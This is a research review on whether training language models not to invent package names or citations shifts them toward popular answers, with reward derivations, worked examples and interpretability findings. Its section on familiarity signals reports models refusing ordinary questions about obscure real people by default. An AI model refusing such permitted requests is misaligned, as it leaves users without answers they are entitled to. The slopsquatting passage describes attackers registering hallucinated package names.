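# Does training language models not to invent names push them toward popular choices?

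## Background on invented names, penalties and popularity bias

Large language models often answer requests by naming something, such as a software package, research paper, court case or product. Some of the things they name do not exist. Developers train models not to invent names, but a model penalized for doing so could learn to favor famous names, even when an obscure one would serve the user better.

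Suppose a geophysicist asks a coding assistant for a Python library that reads SEG-Y, a file format for seismic surveys that few programmers outside geophysics encounter. The assistant might suggest NumPy, the standard library for numerical arrays, which can load the raw bytes, but the geophysicist would then have to decode the file's headers by hand. It might instead suggest segyio, a specialist library that handles this format but has a small fraction of NumPy's users. Or it could give a plausible name, call it package X, that nobody has ever published.

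Training that punishes package X makes package X less likely and shifts its probability to other responses. The probability could move to segyio, which would help the geophysicist, or to NumPy, which is a safe but mediocre answer. It could also move to *abstention*, which means declining to give a name or saying that one is not sure of it. The outcome depends partly on the arithmetic of the reward, which the next section covers.

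Package X is an *invented name*, meaning a package, citation, product or other entity that a model presents as real but that does not exist. An *existence penalty* is any training signal that lowers a model's score for giving an invented name, regardless of the name's relevance to the request. For example, a check against the list of published packages separates package X from the other two, but it does not show that segyio is a better answer than NumPy.

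Nobody appears to have tested this directly by training a model only with a penalty for inventing names and then measuring the popularity of the real names it still produces. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies of software packages, tests of how well models recall facts and citations, and experiments with recommender systems.

### Why models invent names

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some things in that text follow patterns, such as spelling. Others are arbitrary: nothing about a person's name lets anyone work out the person's birthday. For arbitrary facts they prove that, with high probability, a pretrained model's error rate obeys

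$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the share of the N training examples whose question comes up, with an answer, exactly once. |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question c (364 for a birthday), and δ, which pretraining tends to keep small, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. With plenty of data and many possible wrong answers, the last three terms shrink and the first dominates. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthday facts wrong.

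This theorem applies only loosely to package names, because it assumes that the right answer is random, and package names follow conventions. A model can often guess a real name from a description of the task, and a wrong guess still looks like a package name.

Later training could teach a model to abstain rather than guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often does the reverse, because most of the tests developers use to judge models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

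Language models tend to make more factual errors about rare items than popular ones. They seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because the training text repeats it. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of long answers about rivers, disasters and cars. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 on popular entities and 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. Llama, a smaller model, fell from 0.39 to 0.15 on rivers and from 0.48 to 0.18 on disasters. Cars were an exception, with Llama doing about equally badly on popular and rare ones.

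When a model gives a wrong name, the right name's rank among the alternatives also matters. Models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing from a ranked list of candidates. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured the rank of the true answer's first token on questions that models had answered wrongly with high confidence. For well-known entities, fewer than 8.3% of the true answers ranked below 100th. For obscure ones, the median rank was 16 in one model and 42 in another, and in the worse model over a third of the true answers ranked below 100th. Removing the wrong name does little to make a model choose a right name ranked 42nd. These were trivia questions with a single answer, so applying the result to segyio is an inference.

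Popularity does not cleanly separate correct answers from errors, though. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted answers by the popularity of their subject. In the least popular group, 94% were errors associated with a weak internal representation of the subject. In the most popular group, 34% were errors of this kind, and a further 14% were errors whose internal traces looked much like those of correct answers. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, reports that models respond to them much as they do to rare real ones. If a model handles segyio and package X alike, a penalty for naming package X may also make it less likely to name segyio.

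### How often models invent packages

Software packages are the best place to measure how often models invent names. Programmers install packages by name from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, so researchers can look up whether a name is registered.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of invented package names, using 576,000 code samples written by 16 models. Commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models 21.7%. Together, the models invented 205,474 distinct names. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, so few were typing slips. When the researchers ran 500 of the prompts that had produced invented names ten more times, 43% of those names came back every time.

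Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries that November. The models invented between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.80%, so the old gap between open and commercial models has closed among leading models. The gap may remain among smaller models, since Churilov tested no small open ones. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight small open models because earlier studies had found that small models invent packages more often than large ones. Churilov's figures do not cover the stronger models that labs have released since April.

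The five models' invention rates range from 2.15% to 3.39% when counted per answer instead of per package, and GPT-5.4-mini moves from worst to best. It had refused or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, and an answer without packages contains no invented ones. Anyone who judges an existence penalty by its invention rate therefore has to account for refusals and unusable answers.

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave a range of 4.62% to 6.10%, which still circulates. Those versions relied on outdated package lists, which marked as invented 161 names of packages that already existed when the models generated their names. They also counted some correct import statements as inventions, since a package's import name can differ from its registry name. Djire and colleagues found a similar fault in other studies, which had counted modules that ship with the language as inventions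 and so overstated Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. Such errors would do more harm in training than in measurement, because a penalty based on an outdated list would penalize a model for naming new packages, which are seldom popular.

### Why developers act

An attacker can register an invented package name, upload malware under it and wait for a programmer or an automated coding agent to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that a harmless package Bar Lanyado published under a name models kept inventing drew 30,000 downloads in three months. 張 (2026) reports in *幽靈依賴* that another researcher registered react-codeshift, a name coding agents kept writing, in January 2026, and that 237 code repositories pulled it in within weeks. Actual attacks seem rarer than these demonstrations suggest. Churilov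 found that about 1% of invented names became real packages within six months, and at least one of those packages was malicious. But at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

False citations cause a different kind of damage. The lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court cases involving AI-invented material. It listed 712 cases in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 10, 2026, according to the vendor Vaquill. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Invented references are a small share of all references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports a rate of about 0.14% in 50 survey papers,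 though an earlier version of the same study reported 17%.

### How a penalty enters training

The simplest way to discourage invented names is filtered fine-tuning. Developers collect answers, remove those with invented names and train the model further on the rest, as Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues did with 560,000 samples. This method has no explicit penalty, but because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, making the remaining answers more likely makes the invented names less likely.

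Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A developer could pair either segyio or NumPy, as the preferred answer, with package X as the rejected one. A check that looks only at whether packages exist would pass both pairs, even though they make different packages more likely.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, built the most direct existence penalty in the literature. Their method, adaptive unlearning, has the model recommend packages, looks each one up in a copy of the PyPI index, and treats the tokens of real and invented names differently. For an invented name y the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

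$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

where π_θ(y) is the probability that the model in training gives y, π_ref(y) is the same probability in the original model, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength. The loss falls as the model gives y less often than the original did. No other name appears in the formula, so on its own it leaves open what the model should recommend instead. A second term fills the gap by reinforcing real packages, specifically those that the model already names and the index confirms. A third holds the rest of the text close to the original. Invented names fell from 21.23% to 2.56% in the smaller of two models, on prompts that resembled ones the researchers had picked for provoking inventions; what became of the useful packages is a separate matter, which a later section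 takes up.

The index only confirms that a package exists. Training therefore rewards the model for recommending any real package, even one that suits the task badly. This includes a malicious package if an attacker registers it before the developers copy the index.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program or another model scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) combines five scores, including the problems reported by an automatic code checker and the share of tests that the code passes. None of them is called an existence penalty, but the test score should usually work as one, because a program that tries to import a nonexistent package stops before it computes anything. The test score may also penalize real packages that are missing from the testing machine. If the machine has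 NumPy but not segyio, a correct segyio program crashes in the same way. The study did not examine either effect.

Other defenses act only when the model is used, so they cannot change its underlying preferences. Retrieval looks up documents or registry entries and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Restricted decoding limits which tokens the model can choose as it writes; *PackMonitor* (2026) is a recent example for packages. Self-refinement has the model check its own list and try again. These measures can still skew what the user sees. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues filled their retrieval database with the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI, about 3.5% of the registry at the time, so lookups could never return the other 96.5%.

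### Popularity bias and its relatives

Measuring popularity requires a stated ranking, such as packages by downloads or papers by citations. A *popular item* is a real item near the top of the ranking, and a *niche item* is one low in it. Niche items together form the *long tail*, which usually makes up most of the catalog. *Beyond Questions* (2026) ranked a random sample of entities by the number of statements about each in Wikidata, a public database of facts. About 62% had fewer than 20 statements, and 5% had 50 or more.

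*Popularity bias* means recommending popular items more often than their fit to the request warrants. Recommending NumPy to the geophysicist shows this bias, but recommending it for multiplying matrices doesn't, because NumPy is the right tool for that. A *popularity shift* is the change in this bias between a model before and after a given training step. For example, on a hundred requests that specialist libraries serve best, a model might answer NumPy 40 times before the penalty and 60 times after. A high count of popular answers after training isn't enough to show a shift, because the count may have been just as high before.

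*Concentration* means that recommendations fall on fewer distinct items across many requests. For example, a thousand requests that used to bring up 300 different libraries might now bring up 120. *Coverage* measures this as the share of the catalog recommended at least once, so in a catalog of 10,000 libraries it would drop from 3% to 1.2%. *Homogenization* means that different users or requests receive increasingly similar recommendations, as when a seismologist and an astronomer who used to get different lists now get the same five names. These effects often occur together, but they don't have to. For example, a model that recommends the same obscure library to everyone is highly concentrated but has no bias toward popular items.

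Among studies of software packages, the one by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues comes closest to the question. They call a model "conservative" if it names fewer distinct packages, generally the best-known ones, and "verbose" if it names more. Across their 16 models, the conservative ones invented less, and the researchers suggest that code models should keep to a smaller list of well-known packages. The correlation gives limited support for this because it compares different models, not one model before and after a penalty. The plot behind it also counts distinct names without measuring how often the packages are downloaded. The count seems to include invented names, in which case inventing more names would itself make a model look more verbose.

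There is also a second, theoretical reason to expect some narrowing. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. These proofs do not establish whether the missing valid outputs are the obscure ones.

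## How a penalty on invented names could change which real names a model gives

For the usual form of reinforcement learning, a short formula shows where the probability goes when an existence penalty makes package X less likely. If the model can make package X less likely without directly affecting segyio, the relative probabilities of segyio and NumPy stay the same. If it can't, and it makes more mistakes with niche names than with popular ones, NumPy becomes more likely relative to segyio.

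### The formula

Developers usually don't maximize reward alone. They subtract a charge for drifting away from the starting model, so that training doesn't wreck the model's other abilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which for a single request is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

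Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π(y) is the new model's probability of giving it, and π_ref(y) is again the starting model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they diverge. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so the reward dominates when β is small.

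The appendix of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines with a Lagrange multiplier μ, which enforces the rule that probabilities sum to one. At the best π, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

Since μ is the same for every answer, solving for π(y) gives

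$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z rescales the total to one. In other words, ideal training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. Dividing the formula for one answer a by the formula for another answer b removes Z:

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

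NumPy and segyio both exist, so an existence penalty gives them the same reward. The exponent is zero, and the ratio doesn't change. If the old model named NumPy twice as often as segyio, the new one does too. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective, so the formula also holds at DPO's optimum, with the reward implied by the preference pairs.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that when the reward has only two values, as it does here, the optimum approaches the "filtered model" as β approaches zero. The filtered model is the starting model with every invalid answer deleted and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. It is the model closest to the starting model in KL divergence among those that never give an invalid answer.

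The reward favors the filtered model over other models that invent no names only because of the drift penalty. Without it, a model that answers NumPy to every request gets the same reward as one that draws on the whole registry, so nothing in the reward favors keeping segyio. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the drift penalty as needlessly cautious for long chains of reasoning.

### One example, worked twice

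The formula assumes that training can set the probability of each answer separately. An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on this.

Suppose that, over some set of requests, a model tries a popular name 60% of the time and a niche name 40% of the time. "Tries" matters here, because the string it writes may turn out not to exist. Popular attempts yield a real name 99% of the time and niche attempts 70% of the time. The four possible outcomes then have these probabilities:

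- popular and real: 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.594
- popular-looking but invented: 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006
- niche and real: 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.280
- niche-looking but invented: 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.120

Invented names make up 0.006 + 0.120 = 12.6% of the answers. Niche names make up 0.280/0.874 = 32.0% of the real names. The developer now trains with a reward of −1 for an invented name and 0 for a real one, at β = 0.5.

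**In Case A, the model can lower the weight of each invented string separately.** Real names keep their weight, since exp(0) = 1. The total weight of invented names is multiplied by exp(−1/0.5) = 0.135, which takes it from 0.126 to 0.017. The weights sum to 0.874 + 0.017 = 0.891, so inventions fall to 0.017/0.891 = 1.9% of answers. Real niche names rise from 28.0% to 31.4% of all answers and real popular names from 59.4% to 66.7%, so the niche share of real names stays at 32.0%.

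**Case B: the model can change only how often it tries niche names.** Perhaps it can't distinguish its invented niche names from its real ones. Niche attempts then go on failing 30% of the time, and training can alter only the 60/40 split. What counts is the average reward of each kind of attempt, which is −0.01 for popular names and −0.30 for niche ones. Applied to attempts instead of single strings, the formula gives

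- popular attempts: 0.60 × exp(−0.01/0.5) = 0.588
- niche attempts: 0.40 × exp(−0.30/0.5) = 0.220

After rescaling, the model tries popular names 72.8% of the time and niche names 27.2%. Real popular names then make up 0.728 × 0.99 = 72.1% of answers, and real niche names make up 0.272 × 0.70 = 19.0%. The niche share of real names falls from 32.0% to 19.0 / (72.1 + 19.0) = 20.9%, while invented names fall only to 8.9% of answers.

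The penalty in Case B does not depend on downloads. It multiplies the ratio of niche to popular attempts by exp(−(0.30 − 0.01)/0.5) = 0.56, where the exponent depends only on β and the gap between the two invention rates. If the rates were equal, there would be no shift, and a model that invented popular-looking names more often would shift toward niche ones. A shift toward popular names is likely because models usually make more errors about rare things, as the figures for GPT-5 and Llama showed.

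A developer who finds an invention rate of 8.9% too high might lower β to 0.1. Case B's invention rate then falls to 2.0%, about the same as Case A's at β = 0.5, but niche names make up only 2.5% of the real names. So two models can have nearly the same invention rate after training even if one has lost almost all the niche names that the other has kept.

Real models lie somewhere between these cases. A network stores its names in shared weights, so training against package X also affects other names, but the network may carry some internal trace of whether it has met a name before. Suppose that the model can pick out half of its inventions and lower them separately, while the other half remain mixed up with real names. The half it can pick out shrink by the factor 0.135 as in Case A. The remaining niche attempts have weight 0.34, of which 0.06 (17.6%) is invented, so they shrink by exp(−0.176/0.5)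 = 0.70. The result falls between the two cases:

| Situation | Invented names, share of answers | Niche names, share of real names |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Case A, β = 0.5 | 1.9% | 32.0% |
| Half of inventions separable, β = 0.5 | 6.4% | 25.1% |
| Case B, β = 0.5 | 8.9% | 20.9% |
| Case B, β = 0.1 | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The next section covers the evidence on which row a given model resembles. A later section applies a remedy to the same example.

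### A model that collapses onto a few answers

Dymetman built a toy model in which something like Case B goes nearly to its limit. Its answers are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of them. The starting model gives a valid sequence about 35% of the time. Dymetman then trained a restricted model that chooses the third token based only on the second, not the first, so it can't reproduce the filtered model.

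As β fell, nearly all of the restricted model's answers became valid, but they also became less varied. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can get right by repeating the previous token. The filtered model would have given about 49% of its probability to the other six valid sequences. At β = 0.1, the restricted model put 97% on 000 alone.

Dymetman argues that the restriction isn't the only cause, because the same restricted model stays much closer to the filtered one when trained with an objective that rewards covering all the valid sequences. That is true, but with that objective the model gave valid answers only about 39% of the time, so for this model, more variety meant fewer valid answers.

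Even without the restriction, a model that could represent the filtered model still collapsed when training began at a very small β, because the early steps moved it toward whatever raised validity fastest. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. Dymetman presents collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, and a toy experiment with 27 sequences can't show how strong the effect is in a large model.

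The sequences that survived were those the restricted model could most easily get right. The toy setup has no equivalent of popularity. If the same thing happened with package names, the surviving names would tend to be popular only to the extent that models get popular names right more reliably than other names.

### When the model can abstain

Suppose the model can now abstain for a reward of 0, instead of always having to give a name. Under the bare existence penalty, a name with probability p of being real has an expected reward of −(1 − p), so no name has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Only the drift charge keeps the model answering. In Case B with β = 0.5, the ratio of abstentions to popular attempts rises by a factor of exp(0.02) = 1.02, and the ratio of abstentions to niche attempts rises by a factor of exp(0.60) = 1.82. Abstention therefore replaces mostly niche names.

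A developer who wants answers has to pay for them, say with +1 for a real name, −λ for an invented one and 0 for abstaining. Naming then beats abstaining when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.75 for λ = 3 and 0.9 for λ = 9. In the example, niche attempts give real names 70% of the time, which is above only the first threshold. Popular attempts, at 99%, stay above the threshold until λ reaches 99. If the model can't distinguish its real niche names from its invented ones, then at λ = 3 the reward favors abstaining on every niche attempt, including the 70% that would have been real. If the model can tell them apart, each name's reliability is close to either 1 or 0, and the real ones are above all three thresholds. The drift penalty makes the shift toward abstaining gradual instead of abrupt, but doesn't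 change its direction.

Abstention also complicates the counting. If the model at λ = 3 stops attempting niche names, popular names go from 68% of its real names to 100%, even though it recommends the same popular names as before. Giving a user with an unusual request no name is a different harm from giving them NumPy, and perhaps a smaller one.

Kalai and colleagues start with the confidence threshold and set the penalty to match. They propose telling the model in each test question to answer only if it is more than t confident, and giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. Setting λ = t/(1 − t) turns λ/(1 + λ) into t, so the two rules are identical. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 (the paper mistakenly gives 2) and 9 points for t = 0.9.

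Others had already penalized wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold and that mainstream tests should adopt the rule, since nine of the ten tests they reviewed grade answers simply as right or wrong. They argue that if the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will score higher on some tests and a bold one on others, so no model is best in general. If the threshold is stated, a single model can be best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. They call this behavioral calibration, and testers can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

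A stated threshold is useful for niche names because it lets users choose how confident the model must be before it gives one. A programmer who intends to look up each suggestion could set t at 0.5 and see names the model is 70% sure are real, while someone running an agent that installs packages unattended could set it at 0.9 to exclude them.

But Kalai and colleagues score whether an answer is correct, while an existence penalty depends only on whether the name is real. If a model answering the geophysicist gets segyio's name right in 70% of attempts, trying for segyio has an expected existence score of 0.70 − 0.30λ, against 0.99 − 0.01λ for NumPy. NumPy scores higher at every λ, so letting the model abstain doesn't make segyio the better choice. A grader who scored correctness could mark NumPy wrong because it doesn't read the file's headers, which would remove NumPy's advantage.

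### Validity against breadth

Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that avoiding invalid outputs conflicts with covering all the valid ones. These proofs treat a "language" as just a set of strings, and an output is valid if it belongs to the set.

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) model language generation as a game between an adversary and a generator. The game starts with a countable list of candidate languages, meaning that the languages can be numbered even if there are infinitely many. Each language contains infinitely many strings. The adversary secretly picks one language, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each step, the generator must produce a string that the adversary hasn't yet shown, and it is never told whether that string belongs to K. The generator succeeds if, from some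 step onward, every string it produces belongs to K. They proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list.

The algorithm succeeds by narrowing the range of strings it produces. Suppose there are only two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length, and the adversary has so far shown only even-length strings. Another even-length string is valid whichever candidate is K, but an odd-length string is valid only if K contains all strings. With infinitely many candidates, the algorithm may keep narrowing forever and draw on an ever smaller share of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this loss of range is avoidable.

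Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most interesting lists of candidate languages, a generator can't learn to cover all of the true language K while avoiding strings outside it. In their version, the examples are random draws from K. A generator is *consistent* if, as the examples accumulate, the probability that it can output anything outside K (or repeat a training example) goes to zero. It has *breadth* if the probability that it can output every unseen string of K goes to one. They showed that no generator in a very general class, which includes any model that writes one token at a time, can have both properties when the list is not "identifiable in the limit", meaning that no algorithm can reliably work out from examples alone which language is K. The idea of the proof is that if a generator could output exactly the strings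 of K, one could identify K by comparing the generator's possible outputs with each candidate language.

Weakening the demand slightly doesn't help. Kalavasis and colleagues also ruled out generators that miss only finitely many strings, provided that the set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) studied the same question in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* and constructed a list for which no generator of any kind succeeds.

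These theorems assume that the learner sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the learner also sees strings labeled as invalid, consistency and breadth are compatible for every countable list. A penalty based on a registry supplies such labels, so the theorems are a poor argument that penalties must narrow a model's range. If anything, they favor penalties. But the guarantee applies as the number of examples grows without limit, and developers label only the names that their model happens to produce during training.

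The conflict also eases if the generator only has to cover a good part of K. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, list the strings of K in a fixed order and ask what fraction of the first N the generator ever produces as N grows. The lowest value to which this fraction keeps returning is the lower density. The original algorithm can have a lower density of zero, but they found one that eventually makes no errors and keeps the lower density above a fixed positive number. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), later work raised that number to 1/2 for every countable list. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary can always reveal half of the strings before the generator produces them.

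Average coverage of 1/2 can hide large gaps. For example, a model might be able to name half the packages on PyPI but none for seismology. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* therefore also measures coverage within every sufficiently long stretch of the ordering, and by that measure validity and coverage conflict again. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) gives the best local coverage achievable for each language. It also shows that a generator with the best possible coverage of one language may necessarily have worse coverage if the target is a different language.

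Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, add deadlines. They rank strings by preference and count a string only if the generator produces it in time. For example, if the string at rank i has a deadline of i² steps, the 100th string must appear by step 10,000. They found a list of languages on which every generator that eventually stops making errors has a timely density of zero, whatever the deadlines. The adversary spends a long time showing strings from a small language inside K. A generator that avoids errors has to stay within the small language, since that might be the whole target language, so it misses the deadlines for the rest of K.

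Allowing a few errors removes this obstacle. The generator that Ganju and colleagues propose usually follows a safe algorithm but occasionally guesses from a growing list of candidates. Its error rate goes to zero over time, and it reaches the optimal timely density of 1/2 whenever the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank. With proportional deadlines, the density remains zero in the worst case. The error rate also must not fall too quickly. For the i² deadlines, the error rate after t steps has to shrink more slowly than 1/√t. Generators that eventually make no errors could already reach a breadth of 1/2 without deadlines, so the occasional errors help only with reaching it on time.

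These results are all about coverage, and popularity can shift without any loss of coverage because the definition of breadth depends only on which strings a generator can output, not on how often it outputs them. In Case B, niche names fell from 32.0% to 20.9% of real names, but every one of them remained possible. An ordinary language model typically gives every string at least a tiny probability, so under a literal reading of the definitions it has full breadth and is never consistent. The theorems also require K to be infinite, whereas PyPI is a finite list that a program can look up, so they don't rule out a system that uses the registry to name every package and invent none.

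## Checking whether the model can tell invented names from obscure real ones

A penalty spares niche names, as in Case A, if the model can tell invented names from obscure real ones, and otherwise falls on niche names too, as in Case B. A developer can check this before any training by testing how well the model separates a list of invented names from a list of obscure real ones.

A model may distinguish invented names from obscure real ones in its answers or only in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. It can sound equally confident about both kinds of name even when a simple classifier could tell them apart from its activations. In that case, training might be able to use information that the answers don't yet reflect.

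### How models answer questions about invented names

*PhantomBench* (June 2026) contains 62,411 nonexistent concepts, all made from pieces of real ones. For technical terms, its builders fused words and swapped them into real phrases, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For events and creative works, they attached a rarer phrase to a common pattern, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human". They then searched 3.4 billion documents and dropped any candidate that appeared in them, which removed 28% of the candidates.

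The six models that took the full test described a nonexistent concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which took a smaller version, showed a wider gap, failing 6% of the existence questions about invented terms and 42% of the meaning questions. So a model can often recognize an invented name when asked directly, yet treat it as real when the question assumes it is. Coding assistants usually get the second kind of question, since a request for a library presumes that one exists.

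Across 64 combinations of eight models, four question types and two lists (terms and entities), the rate of abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with the rate on rare real concepts, which appeared at most 15 times in the documents. Its correlation with the rate on common concepts was 0.306.

The correlation shows that whatever makes a model cautious about invented names tends to make it cautious about rare real ones too, but not that the model mistakes an individual real name, such as segyio, for an invented one. Suppose a model abstains on 90%, 70% and 50% of invented names under three types of question, and on 50%, 30% and 10% of rare real ones. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the model abstains far more often on invented names under all three types.

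*PhantomBench* also sorted the abstentions by type, such as admitting uncertainty or suggesting a similar name. The mix of types was much the same for invented and rare concepts, with a median distance of 0.09 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median distance between invented and common concepts was 0.43. So the way a model abstains gives little clue to whether a name is invented or rare.

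Refusal rates for separate groups of names are available for one model, Google's Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked it about Polish athletes, with 42 names in each group. It refused to answer for 24% of the famous athletes, 81% of the obscure real ones and 64% of the invented ones. With groups this small, the gap between 81% and 64% could be chance, but there is no sign that the model refused less often for obscure real names than for invented ones. Refusing to describe someone isn't quite the same as denying that they exist, but neither helps a user looking for an obscure name.

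The refusals also depended heavily on the kind of name. In a larger set, Gemma refused 52% to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of those about real cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a general caution about biographies. Anyone who compared invented people with real towns would therefore mistake that caution for an ability to spot invented names.

### Signals of familiarity inside the model

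Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested whether Gemma 2, an older Google model, shows internal signs of recognizing a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features fired almost exclusively on names the model could recall facts about, and others almost exclusively on names it couldn't. The best features worked across basketball players, films, cities and songs. One "unknown" feature fired on the invented name "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song.

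These features affect what the model does. Turning up the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter version made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and even refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Turning up the "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

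Ferrando and colleagues took entities from Wikidata and called one "unknown" if the model got every tested fact about it wrong. Nearly all of those entities are presumably real, so the "unknown" features mark a lack of knowledge. This is a problem for an existence penalty, because an obscure package can trigger the features just as an invented one can. The features also fired more on 283 real songs that the models had little chance to learn about because they were released after the training data ended.

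Claude seems to work similarly. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude declines to answer by default, which surprised its researchers. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined to answer about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, until researchers artificially added signals of familiarity. If familiarity switches off the refusal, Claude would also decline to answer about real names that are too unfamiliar to switch it off.

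Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the version of Gemma 2 that had only been pretrained, and the same features controlled refusals in the finished chat model. They suggest that later training repurposed an existing mechanism. An existence penalty might do the same, because a familiarity signal that is already in the model is easy to reinforce. That would push the model toward Case B. No one has shown that this happens, and training could instead reinforce a finer distinction between obscure and invented names, if the model has one.

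Brzezinka's *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measured how large that finer difference is in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen name from one list scores higher than a randomly chosen name from the other. A value of 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. One score reflected how concentrated the model's neural activity was just before it answered. The other came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. The results for athletes were:

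| Comparison | Concentration of activity | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous against obscure real | 0.97–1.00 | 0.998–1.00 |
| Obscure real against invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

The models separated famous athletes from obscure ones almost perfectly, but obscure ones from invented ones much less well. The smallest model's score of 0.70 may be due to chance, because Brzezinka reported the best layer of each model, and picking the best of many layers can produce a score of about 0.70 even with randomly shuffled labels. The probe's scores are well above what shuffling produces.

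Even those results may overstate the models' ability to tell the names apart, because an invented name can look odd. In the larger follow-up, with 1,200 real and 240 invented names, a classifier given only the names' letters reached an AUROC of 0.786. The probes reached 0.86 to 0.93 in the largest model of each of four families. They pick up something beyond spelling, but spelling alone is enough to get most of their improvement over chance.

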